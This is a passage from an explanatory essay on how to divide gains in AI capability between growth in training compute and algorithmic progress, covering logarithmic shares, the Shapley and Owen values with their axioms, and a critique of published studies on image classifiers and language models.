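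They also call the extrapolation naive, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. They don't find this surprising, because early researchers probably never trained their models with large amounts of compute. The 22,000 figure therefore comes from compounding a yearly rate over nine years, not from a direct comparison of models. Their better-known range of 60 to 95 percent for compute's share comes from a separate Shapley calculation.

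Logarithms also let them measure the importance of a single invention. The conference version gives the Transformer a median compute-equivalent gain of 9.6, somewhat above the 7.2 quoted earlier. Dividing ln 9.6 by ln 20,000 gives 0.23, so by this measure the Transformer accounts for 23 percent of the algorithmic gains over the nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

### Two ways to state algorithmic progress

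More recent estimates cover more than next-word prediction. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the researchers combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from scaling and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Algorithmic progress is a rise in b over time.

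They express that rise in two ways. With compute fixed, capability rises each year by the increase in b, Δb, which has a central value of 0.297 units. With capability fixed, the compute required falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) a year, which is about 6 at their central value of k = 0.168.

Both definitions imply the same compute share. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.270 units of capability a year and algorithms add 0.297, so compute's share is 48 percent. Comparing ln 5 with 0.297/0.168 gives the same share because k cancels, though rounding the algorithmic factor to 6 first gives 47 percent. Capability on this scale is logarithmic in compute, so the contributions add without adjustment.

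The weak point is k. To estimate it without mixing in algorithmic progress, the researchers used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe.

| Model family | k | Fall in compute requirement per year | Compute share if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 50% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 54% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 35% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the growth rates and don't appear in the paper. With a smaller k, extra compute adds less capability, so algorithms account for more of the observed progress. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range for the fall in the compute requirement is 1× to 50× a year, which puts compute's share between 100 and 29 percent at fivefold compute growth.

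### Current growth rates

Growth in compute is better known than algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that there is little data on the training compute of models released since 2024, so the trend is least certain for the newest models.

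Estimates for algorithms differ far more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.5× a year for pre-training at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale. Epoch AI's newsletter gives 10× a year as its best guess, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. The 9× in the table also comes from the Rosetta Stone paper, and measures progress among the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable ones. The shares are again calculated from the growth rates, using fivefold growth in compute.

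| Source of the efficiency rate | Efficiency growth per year | Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5× | 80% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5× | 64% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 59% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6× | 47% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9× | 42% |
| Epoch AI, newsletter | 10× | 41% |

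If algorithms improve 3.5× a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues derive from time horizons, compute's share would be 56 percent. The uncertainty in compute's growth rate matters less. With algorithms at 3× a year, compute's share is 56 percent if compute grows 4× a year and 62 percent if it grows 6×.

Compute contributes more than algorithms if algorithms improve by less than fivefold a year. Published estimates of that improvement fall on both sides of fivefold, so it is unclear which contributes more.

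*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest efficiency estimate. It pools four earlier estimates into a rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Combined with fivefold compute growth, this would give compute a 64 percent share, but the combination is doubtful. Tadepalli is mainly interested in how much less compute it takes to *run* a model at a given level of performance, while the fivefold growth is in training compute.

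Other recent work starts from the total growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts this at about 10× a year, which it calls conservative, and growth in training compute at about 4×. That leaves about 2.5× for algorithms. Since the logarithms add, compute's share is log 4 / log 10, or about 60 percent.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares nearly 5,000-fold growth in frontier training compute with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithmic improvements that developers share, which gives compute a logarithmic share of 81 percent. The 7.5-fold figure excludes proprietary methods. Developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability, and if a frontier developer had gained that whole factor over the period on top of the shared improvements, compute's share would fall to 58 percent.

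Compute's share can fall even if algorithms improve no faster than before. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If growth in training compute slowed from 5× to 2.5× a year while algorithms kept improving 3× a year, compute's share would drop from 59 to 45 percent. Effective compute would then grow 7.5× a year instead of 15×.

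## How does the Shapley value divide a joint gain?

Unlike the log-mean formula, which took slightly more of the overlap from algorithms than from compute, the Shapley value takes the same amount from each. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players gain by working together and then have to divide what they gained.

### From players to causes

A cooperative game consists of a list of players and a function v, which gives the payoff that each group of players can secure without the others. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) uses the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land, where neither the landlord nor the peasants can earn anything without the other. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which their arrival raises the payoff, averaged equally over all the orders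 in which the players could arrive.

Suppose three peasants can each harvest one sack of corn from a landlord's land. The landlord is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or fourth, and the arrival adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 sacks respectively. The average is 1.5 sacks, half of the harvest. If any one peasant could bring in the whole harvest alone, arriving first would still add nothing, but arriving in any other position would add the full harvest, so the landlord's share would rise to three quarters.

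For n players, the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The players in the formula need not be people. Shorrocks's *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (2013), which had circulated since 1999, applied it to economic statistics such as measures of inequality. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes the general recipe, in which a model's inputs are the players and its outcome is the payoff. Economists have used it to split a regression's explanatory power among its variables and to account for differences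 in wealth by race.

For AI progress, the players are compute and algorithms. The payoff v(S) is the reduction in reducible loss when the factors in S take their new values and the others keep their old ones. The earlier model is the baseline, so v is zero for the empty group. Compute and algorithms don't bargain, so the random order is only a way of averaging counterfactuals.

### Half of the interaction each

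With two factors there are two orders, so compute's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last:

φ(compute) = ½ v(C) + ½ [v(CA) − v(A)]

Here v(C) is the gain from compute alone, v(A) the gain from algorithms alone and v(CA) the joint gain. Rearranging gives

φ(compute) = v(C) + ½ [v(CA) − v(C) − v(A)]

The bracket is the interaction term, so each factor gets what it achieves alone plus half the interaction, whatever the interaction's sign or size.

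In the running example the interaction is −0.222:

| | Gain alone | Half of the interaction | Shapley value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | 0.602 | −0.111 | 0.491 | 65.5% |
| **Algorithms** | 0.369 | −0.111 | 0.258 | 34.5% |
| **Total** | 0.971 | −0.222 | 0.749 | 100% |

The 65.5 percent is also the midpoint of the two sequential shares, 80.4 and 50.7 percent.

The equal deduction removes 30 percent of algorithms' stand-alone gain but only 18 percent of compute's. Shrinking both gains by the same proportion seems at least as natural to me, and would give compute 0.602/0.971, or 62.0 percent of the joint gain. But this proportional rule is undefined when neither factor achieves anything alone, because it then divides zero by zero, and it also breaks one of the axioms below.

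### Three factors, six orders

Suppose the 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency in the running example came from a new architecture and better-chosen training data, each worth a factor of 10. With compute, there are now three players. Each row below adds them in a different order and shows how much each one lowers reducible loss.

| Order | Compute | Architecture | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
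| Compute, architecture, data | 0.602 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Compute, data, architecture | 0.602 | 0.065 | 0.082 |
| Architecture, compute, data | 0.478 | 0.206 | 0.065 |
| Data, compute, architecture | 0.478 | 0.065 | 0.206 |
| Architecture, data, compute | 0.380 | 0.206 | 0.163 |
| Data, architecture, compute | 0.380 | 0.163 | 0.206 |
| **Average** | **0.487** | **0.131** | **0.131** |

Every row adds up to 0.749. Compute comes first in two of the six orders, second in two and last in two. The weights are therefore 1/3 for its gain alone, 1/6 for its gain after architecture, 1/6 for its gain after data quality and 1/3 for its gain after both. Compute's share of the total is 65.0 percent.

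Erdil and Besiroglu, who use this method, compare it to a standard step in algebra. When a quantity depends on the order of its inputs, averaging it over all possible orders gives a result that does not.

Three factors have four interactions, one for each pair and one for the part of the gain that only all three together explain. Game theorists call these Harsanyi dividends. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) expresses the Shapley value as an equal split of each dividend among the players involved in it. In the table, compute's gain alone is 0.6019. Its half of the two pair interactions lowers this by 0.1238, and its third of the three-way interaction adds 0.0085, which gives a Shapley value of 0.4866.

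The number of cells doubles with each added factor, from four cells for two factors to eight for three and 1,024 for ten. Historical data still cover only the first and the last.

### The axioms

One could average over orders because there is no reason to favor one order over another. Researchers usually cite a stronger argument, which lists conditions that a fair division should meet and proves that only one rule meets all of them. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, names four: efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Shapley's 1953 list had three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, because one condition combined efficiency and the null player axiom.

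*Efficiency* means that the players' values add up to the whole payoff. If the joint gain is 0.749, the contributions of compute and algorithms must sum to 0.749. This rules out crediting each factor with the gain it produces on its own, since those gains sum to 0.971.

*Symmetry* means that two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value. In the SAT-solving experiment, better hardware alone and better solvers alone each added 37 solved problems, so each must get half of the joint gain of 111.

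Under the *null player* axiom, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. A second cluster of chips that stood idle throughout training would be a null player. An algorithm that does nothing on the old budget but lowers loss on the new one is not, and it gets half of the gain that depends on it. Audoly and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one variable affects the outcome only through its product with another. That variable has no effect alone but still gets half of the product term.

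*Additivity*, a less intuitive condition, requires that if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two separate games. If we measure progress by reducible loss on English text plus reducible loss on code, for example, compute's contribution to the total must equal its contribution on English plus its contribution on code. The proportional rule from earlier breaks this condition.

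Despite additivity, an input's Shapley values for two successive periods need not add up to its value for the whole period. If we split the running example into two equal rounds and calculate Shapley values within each, compute gets 66.4 percent of the total loss reduction instead of 65.5. The results differ because the whole period includes cells, such as the final compute budget with the original algorithms, that neither round contains.

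### Why only one rule works

The proof for two factors is short because any two-player game is the sum of three simpler ones. In the first, the payoff is v(C) whenever compute is present, so algorithms are a null player and compute gets all of v(C). In the second, algorithms get all of v(A) for the same reason. In the third, the payoff is the interaction term if both factors are present and zero otherwise. The factors are symmetric in this game, so they split the payoff equally. By additivity, each factor gets its gain alone plus half of the interaction term. For more players, the same argument uses the Harsanyi dividends.

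The proof relies heavily on additivity, which is also the hardest axiom to defend as a matter of fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that we can do without it. He keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with *strong monotonicity*: if a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, the player's value in the first game must not be lower. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. Suppose a new scaling law implied that extra compute lowers loss by more than we thought, with both the old and the new algorithms. Under a strongly monotonic rule, compute's contribution could not fall as a result, though its percentage share could if the total grew faster.

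Young's proof needs only the weaker assumption that a player's value depends solely on that player's marginal contributions. In the running example, compute's marginal contributions are 0.602 under the old algorithms and 0.380 under the new ones, and its Shapley value is their mean, 0.491. The steady-path calculation in the previous section credited compute with 0.499. This does not contradict the theorem, because that calculation also uses the losses between the four cells.

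Shapley's original theorem and Young's both assumed that the players' joint payoff is at least the sum of their separate payoffs. The reduction in loss violates this assumption, since the joint reduction is 0.749 and the separate reductions sum to 0.971. A later proof from Shapley's axioms dropped the assumption. Neyman's proof needs the axioms to hold only for games built from the one under study and its subgames, so a researcher who wants to divide AI progress need not take a view on how to divide gains in unrelated games.

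The theorem determines how to divide a given payoff among given players. Researchers disagree about whether axioms designed for dividing payoffs suit questions about causes. Even someone who accepts all the axioms has to choose the payoff and the players, and both choices affect the answer.

### The unit of the payoff

Shapley assumed that all players measure their gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely, like money. For cases without money, he proposed inventing exchange rates between the players' gains. In the landlord's game, the price of corn provides the scale. AI progress has no such price, so the researcher chooses the scale.

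Some changes of unit are harmless. Additivity implies that multiplying the payoff by a constant multiplies every value by that constant, so it makes no difference whether we measure loss with natural logarithms or in bits. Curved transformations do matter. Here is the running example, with the same two factors and the same growth, in five units:

| Unit of the payoff | Compute's Shapley share |
|---|---|
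| Effective compute, in factors of ten | 66.7% |
| Reducible loss | 65.5% |
| Time horizon, in minutes | 52.7% |
| Effective compute | 50.5% |
| Pass or fail, where passing needs a loss below 0.3 | 50.0% |

In the fourth row, effective compute rises from 1 to 1,000,000, a gain of 999,999. New compute alone adds 9,999 and new algorithms alone add 99. The other 989,901, or 99 percent of the gain, is interaction, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two. Compute gets about 504,950 and algorithms get about 495,050.

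With growth factors g_C and g_A, compute's share in this unit is

½ + (g_C − g_A) / [2 (g_C × g_A − 1)]

The second term is tiny when both factors are large. With a 100-fold gain from algorithms, compute's share cannot exceed 50.5 percent, even if compute grows a billionfold. For the millionfold growth in compute and 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues give for language models, compute's share would be 50.002 percent. A method that returns nearly the same answer for almost any input measures little, so I would not use effective compute itself as the payoff. But the axioms do not exclude it, since all five rows satisfy them.

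Researchers can test how much their choice of unit affects the shares. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their split using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy, and the shares changed by less than three percentage points.

### The list of players

In the original two-factor example, compute's 10,000-fold growth could have come from 100 times as many chips and 100 times as much work per chip. If we count these separately, chips, work per chip and algorithms are three players that each multiply effective compute by 100. By symmetry, each gets a third of the gain. Compute's two parts together get 66.7 percent, up from 50.5 percent when we counted compute as one player, even though the history and the unit are the same.

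This happens because whichever factor comes last gets nearly all the credit in this unit. Algorithms come last in half of the orders with two players, but in only a third with three.

Splitting algorithms into architecture and data quality, as in the six-order table, has the opposite effect. Compute then comes last in a third of the orders, and its share of the gain in effective compute falls to 37.0 percent.

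| Players | Compute's share of the loss reduction | Compute's share of the gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, algorithms | 65.5% | 50.5% |
| Chips, work per chip, algorithms | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Compute, architecture, data quality | 65.0% | 37.0% |

The values in the loss column barely change, because the interaction in loss is much smaller relative to the total. Anyone who reports a Shapley share in a unit with a large interaction should therefore explain how they chose the list, and preferably try another list.

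In a version of his farming example where every player owns a little land and supplies a little labour, Shapley found that splitting the players into smaller ones hardly changes the values, provided each player was already small compared with the whole. That condition isn't met when the only two players are compute and algorithms.

If we cut both factors into tenfold steps, four for compute and two for algorithms, the six steps are identical players. Compute therefore gets four sixths of the gain, measured in any unit that depends only on effective compute. Finer cuts give the same share. With infinitely many tiny players, the Shapley value is an integral along a path on which all inputs grow in proportion. When the inputs are the logarithms of compute and efficiency, this is the steady path of the previous section, and compute's share is again 66.7 percent.

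So extreme subdivision removes the dependence on the unit as well as on the list. I'm not sure how reassuring this is. Subdivision works for compute, which a developer can increase by any amount, but an invention like the Transformer doesn't come in tiny pieces. Another reading is that the Shapley value gives a stable answer here once it has turned into the logarithmic split.

### Keeping groups together

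Another fix is to specify which players belong together. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, does this by averaging only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. If chips and work per chip form a group, algorithms can come first or last but never between them, which leaves four of the six possible orders.

Algorithms add 99 to effective compute if they come first and 990,000 if they come last. Each case occurs in half of the remaining orders, so algorithms get 49.5 percent, the same as when compute was one player. He and colleagues state that, in general, a group's total under the Owen value equals the Shapley value it would have if each group were a single player, so splitting compute into finer parts no longer changes its total.

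The Shapley–Owen value is a natural fit for factors that come in levels. Scaling might divide into compute and data, and compute into chips, time and chip speed. *Decompositions of inequality measures from the perspective of the Shapley–Owen value* (2022) deals with incomes from several primary sources, each made up of secondary ones.

The first drawback is that equal factors no longer get equal credit. Chips, work per chip and algorithms each multiply effective compute by 100, but the Owen value gives them 25.2, 25.2 and 49.5 percent of the gain. He and colleagues list Owen's axioms, which replace Shapley's symmetry with two weaker conditions, one for players within the same group and one for whole groups. Chips would get more credit outside the group, a third of the gain. Game theorists call this the join-bargaining paradox, because one would expect negotiators to gain by joining forces.

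The second cost is that someone has to draw the groups, and the axioms give no guidance on where. Data quality is the awkward case in AI. It usually counts as part of algorithms, but one could argue that it belongs with the resources a developer buys. In the example with compute, architecture and data quality, compute's own share depends on where data quality goes:

| Data quality belongs with | Compute's share of the loss reduction | Compute's share of the gain in effective compute |
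|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 65.5% | 50.5% |
| Neither | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| Compute | 64.7% | 30.2% |

Nested splits first divide the gain among groups and then divide each group's amount among its members, and they can differ in how they do the second step. Suppose chips had grown 1,000-fold and work per chip 10-fold. The Owen value, which is one such split, then gives chips 27.7 percent of the gain in effective compute and work per chip 22.7 percent, because it takes account of what each would have been worth in combination with algorithms. A simpler nested split calculates the members' Shapley values within the group alone and divides the rest of the group's amount equally, which gives them 25.3 and 25.2 percent. Both pairs add up to the same 50.5 percent for compute, apart from rounding.

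## What did the Shapley studies of vision and language models find?

Two studies have used the Shapley value to divide AI progress. Erdil and Besiroglu studied image classifiers in 2022 and credited algorithms with 25 to 70 percent of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared. Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024 and credited algorithms with 5 to 40 percent.

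Both teams filled the empty cells with a formula fitted to historical models. Its inputs are a model's resources, such as compute and training data, and the date the model appeared. It has no input for the algorithms themselves, so any improvement that the date predicts, after allowing for the resources, counts as algorithmic progress. These studies therefore calculate algorithmic progress between two models as a fitted yearly rate multiplied by the time between them.

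### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu collected 124 classifiers tested on ImageNet, with at most three from each paper. Most of the papers don't report training compute, so they usually had to estimate it. For example, they multiplied the operations in one forward pass through the network by the number of images, the number of times the model went through them, and three, since training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. They left out later re-implementations of old models, which may benefit from better software libraries.

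Their fitted formula for accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly with its first guess, is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, measured in images, and both are multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012. Both logarithms are therefore zero for AlexNet, and its predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7 percent. Its real accuracy was about 63 percent.

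To see how the shares come out, take a model that appeared five years after AlexNet and trained on the same images with ten times the compute. The formula gives all four cells:

| Predicted accuracy | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet's compute** | 60.7% | 73.2% |
| **Ten times the compute** | 66.4% | 76.7% |

Compute adds 5.8 points if it is counted first and 3.6 if it is counted last, an average of 4.7. The five years of algorithmic progress add 12.5 points if counted first and 10.3 if counted last, an average of 11.4. Algorithms therefore get 71 percent of the gain. This is almost exactly the published split for ResNeXt-101, a later network that trained on the same number of images as AlexNet.

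But any model from 2017 with ten times AlexNet's compute gets the same 71 percent, even one that repeats AlexNet's recipe, so the result doesn't depend on what the designers of ResNeXt-101 did.

One year is worth as much in the formula as a 2.8-fold increase in compute (e^(0.159/0.154)). Leaving aside the small yearly trend in D, algorithms get more credit than compute if compute grew less than 2.8-fold a year between two models, and less credit if it grew faster. The published shares follow this pattern:

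| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none added |
| AlexNet → ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none added |
| AlexNet → BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet → ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 → ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

BiT-L and ViT-e are later models that used far more images and compute. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute mattered about equally, with algorithms more important in the early years and compute in the later ones. The formula has a constant yearly rate of algorithmic progress, so this shift comes from faster growth in compute and data, not from a slowdown in algorithmic progress.

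Their table also lists the reduction in error for each pair, and two entries look wrong. The error fell by 27.6 points from AlexNet to ViT-e and by 10.0 from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e, so it must have fallen by 17.6 from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but the table lists 24.0. The entry for ResNet50 has the same problem.

They also split the algorithmic part into better use of compute (C) and better use of data (D). Between AlexNet and ResNet50, the yearly trend in C accounts for 59.7 percent of the improvement and the trend in D for 5.2 percent. The evidence on data is weak, because more than half of the classifiers trained on the same images and the confidence interval for the trend in D includes zero.

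The shares have no error bars, although the coefficients behind them are quite uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the yearly gain in compute efficiency runs from 1.3-fold to 8.6-fold. In the example where compute grew tenfold over five years, or 1.6-fold a year, compute would get more credit than algorithms at the bottom of that interval.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, including 25 they evaluated themselves. Each had results on at least one of three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. For 231 models they knew the test result, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. The main analysis keeps at most three models per paper, which removes about 50 more. They also excluded models that retrieve text from a database or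 learned from a larger model, since these probably scale differently.

They started from the two-input scaling law described earlier and let each term shrink with time. With the coefficients from the version published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the formula for WikiText-103 is

L = 2.47 × N^−0.083 × e^(0.001t) + 2.21 × D^−0.030 × e^(−0.038t)

where L is the loss, t is the time in years, and N and D are the number of parameters and training tokens relative to small reference values. The first term is the error from having too few parameters and the second is the error from having too little text.

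Time has almost no effect on the first term. In the second, each year lowers the error by 3.7 percent, about as much as training on 3.5 times as much text. All of the measured algorithmic progress therefore came from better use of data, while in the vision study nearly all of it came from better use of compute. I wouldn't read much into this contrast, because when Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher trend in one term tended to come with a lower trend in the other. The data therefore determine the combined effect of the two trends much better than how it divides between them. Together, the trends double effective compute every 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months.

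This formula was one of about 90 that they tried: 15 structures, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. They compared the formulas by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each formula to the rest and predicting the missing result. The chosen structure had a mean squared error of about 0.047. A similar structure without a yearly trend had 0.063, so the date helps predict a model's loss.

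The comparison is less helpful for choosing among formulas that include a trend. The best structure had an error of 0.042, but Ho and colleagues preferred theirs because it has fewer parameters and gives a single rate of progress for all three test sets. They also say it beat the structures in which scaling exponents can vary. Their results contradict this for one such structure, which gives Transformers separate exponents and had an error of 0.044.

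### The shares for pairs of language models

The Shapley calculation uses the fitted formula to compare pairs of models. In the preprint, the payoff is the reduction in predicted perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). The "scaling" column below is the sum of the parameter and data columns, and the last column gives the same sum from the preprint.

| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Algorithms | Scaling | Scaling, preprint |
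|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| RNN (2012) → Transformer (2018) | 48.1% | 20.6% | 32.1% | 68.7% | 67.1% |
| RNN (2012) → GPT-2 (2019) | 47.7% | 20.1% | 32.9% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| RNN (2012) → GPT-3 (2021) | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% | 76.2% | 81.0% |
| LSTM (2016) → Transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% | 82.6% | 79.3% |
| LSTM (2016) → GPT-3 (2021) | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
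| Transformer (2018) → GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Transformer (2018) → Gopher (2021) | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% | 87.3% | 87.2% |

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved version of it. Gopher is a large model from DeepMind.

The study's headline claim that compute accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the gains is based on the range of the scaling column, slightly rounded. The lowest figure is 57.3 percent, for the step from the RNN to the LSTM. "Compute" here includes the additional training text.

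Ho and colleagues present the table as illustrative, because it rests on the central estimates of one formula and ignores the uncertainty around them.

The method does not measure the effect of a new architecture separately, and this is clearest in the step from the LSTM to the Transformer. The Transformer was an entirely new design, but the table attributes 82.6 percent of the improvement to additional parameters. The two models trained on the same amount of text, so in the formula they differ only in their number of parameters and the two years between them. Those two years lower the data term by 7 percent, as they would for any model from 2018. If the new architecture brought more than two average years of progress, the formula attributes the excess to parameters.

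The same paper has a second fit, with an additional term for Transformers, which gives the estimate that the architecture is worth 9.6 times the compute. The Shapley table doesn't use this fit. The second fit's published coefficients imply that efficiency grows about 12-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, although the yearly trend might be expected to slow once the Transformer has its own term. I doubt that the faster growth is real. The data probably can't separate the effects of the Transformer, the passage of time and growth in model size. Ho and colleagues also tried fitting only the models that aren't Transformers, and the interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, which includes the possibility that algorithms got worse.

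Short gaps between models have a similar effect. GPT-2 appeared within about a year of the 2018 Transformer, and a year of average algorithmic progress is small next to the increase in parameters and text, so algorithms get 5 percent. The 95 percent at the top of the headline range comes from a brief period of very fast scaling.

### Differences between the two versions

The paper's preprint and conference version have the same headline finding but different numbers, because Ho and colleagues rechecked their data between the two versions and corrected some errors. The exponent on training text fell from 0.040 to 0.030, and the exponent on parameters rose from 0.068 to 0.083. The estimated doubling time for effective compute fell from 8.4 months to 6.1, which raised estimated efficiency growth from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold a year.

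Most of the shares hardly changed between the two versions of the study. The two largest changes are in comparisons that start from the 2012 RNN, where scaling's share of the improvement fell from 75.4 to 67.8 percent for GPT-2 and from 81.0 to 76.2 percent for GPT-3. Citations sometimes mix numbers from the two versions.

### What the yearly trend picks up

The yearly trend includes anything that improved with time and isn't in the formula, such as better data. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, or about a third. A typical year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent. Models also process longer passages at once than they used to, which makes the next word easier to predict. By a rough calculation in the paper, this could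 account for a tenth to more than half of the yearly gain that the study attributes to algorithms.

The trend also depends on how we count training data. The main analysis counts the size of the dataset. But some developers train on the same text many times, so we could instead count every token processed in training, including repeats, or discount the repeats. Papers don't always report the number of passes, so researchers must either drop those models or assume a single pass. The table shows how much this matters, with median doubling times converted into yearly growth.

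| How to count training data | Doubling time of effective compute (95% interval) | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset | 6.1 months (2.6 to 14.8) | 3.9× |
| All tokens seen | 3.0 months (0.9 to 22.0) | 16× |
| All tokens seen, one pass assumed if unknown | 1.7 months (−7.3 to 20.2) | 133× |
| Repeated tokens discounted | 3.4 months (0.9 to 10.9) | 12× |
| Repeated tokens discounted, one pass assumed if unknown | 5.8 months (2.4 to 16.4) | 4.2× |

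Ho and colleagues have good reasons to distrust the second and third rows, since some papers report hundreds of passes over the same text and a model learns little from the later passes. The discounted counts are harder to dismiss, and one of them gives three times as much growth as the main analysis.

A simpler check instead suggests slower progress. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the performance of an earlier one and compared their training compute. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for one reference model and every 16.6 months for another, so efficiency grew only 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold a year. They don't rely on this check because few models qualify and the result depends on the reference model. In the preprint, the same check with different reference models gave halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months.

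### Do better algorithms go with bigger training runs?

Compute and algorithms both improved over time, so a fit can tell them apart only by comparing models from the same period that used different amounts of compute. If a larger 2018 model did better than a smaller one from the same year, the formula attributes the difference to size. This is correct only if the two models' algorithms were equally good or differed in ways unrelated to size.

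Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out the bias that arises when algorithm quality is correlated with model size. If developers with better algorithms also train larger models, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to size, so it understates algorithmic progress and makes compute's share too high. If they train smaller models, the fit underestimates the effect of size, so it overstates algorithmic progress and makes compute's share too low.

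Both patterns are plausible. Companies with strong data engineering probably have both large datasets and good algorithms. But a company whose algorithms are good enough to lead has less reason to pay for a huge training run. Whitfill imagines Anthropic beating xAI with a modest amount of data and then having no incentive to scale further.

To find the size of the error, he simplifies the scaling law to its data term. Rearranging his result gives

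measured r + g = (true r + g) × V / (V + c)

Here r is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and g is the yearly growth in training data, both in natural logarithms. V is the variance of log dataset size among models after we remove its trend over time, and c is the covariance between log dataset size and the part of algorithmic quality that the date doesn't predict.

If efficiency truly grows 3-fold a year and data 5-fold, scaling accounts for 59 percent of the growth in logarithms. If c is only a tenth of V, the fit would instead give efficiency growth of 2.3-fold and a scaling share of 65 percent. If c is minus a tenth of V, it would give 4.1-fold and 53 percent.

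The formula also implies that this bias is worse when compute and time rise together. The more closely dataset size tracks time, the smaller V is, and the larger the bias from a given c.

Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from the language study. He set true algorithmic progress at 45 percent a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithmic quality, running 1,000 simulations for each value. The average estimate was 16.5 percent a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 percent with a correlation of −0.5. He warns that these figures depend on how much he assumed algorithms differ between developers.

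The simulations don't show which direction applies to the real data, but Whitfill offers a clue. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed and vary only the amount of data give an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the true exponent is nine times as high and the yearly coefficient is right, the fit overstates algorithmic progress about ninefold. The 0.04 matches the preprint; with the conference version's 0.030, the factor would be 12, and efficiency would grow only about 1.1-fold a year.

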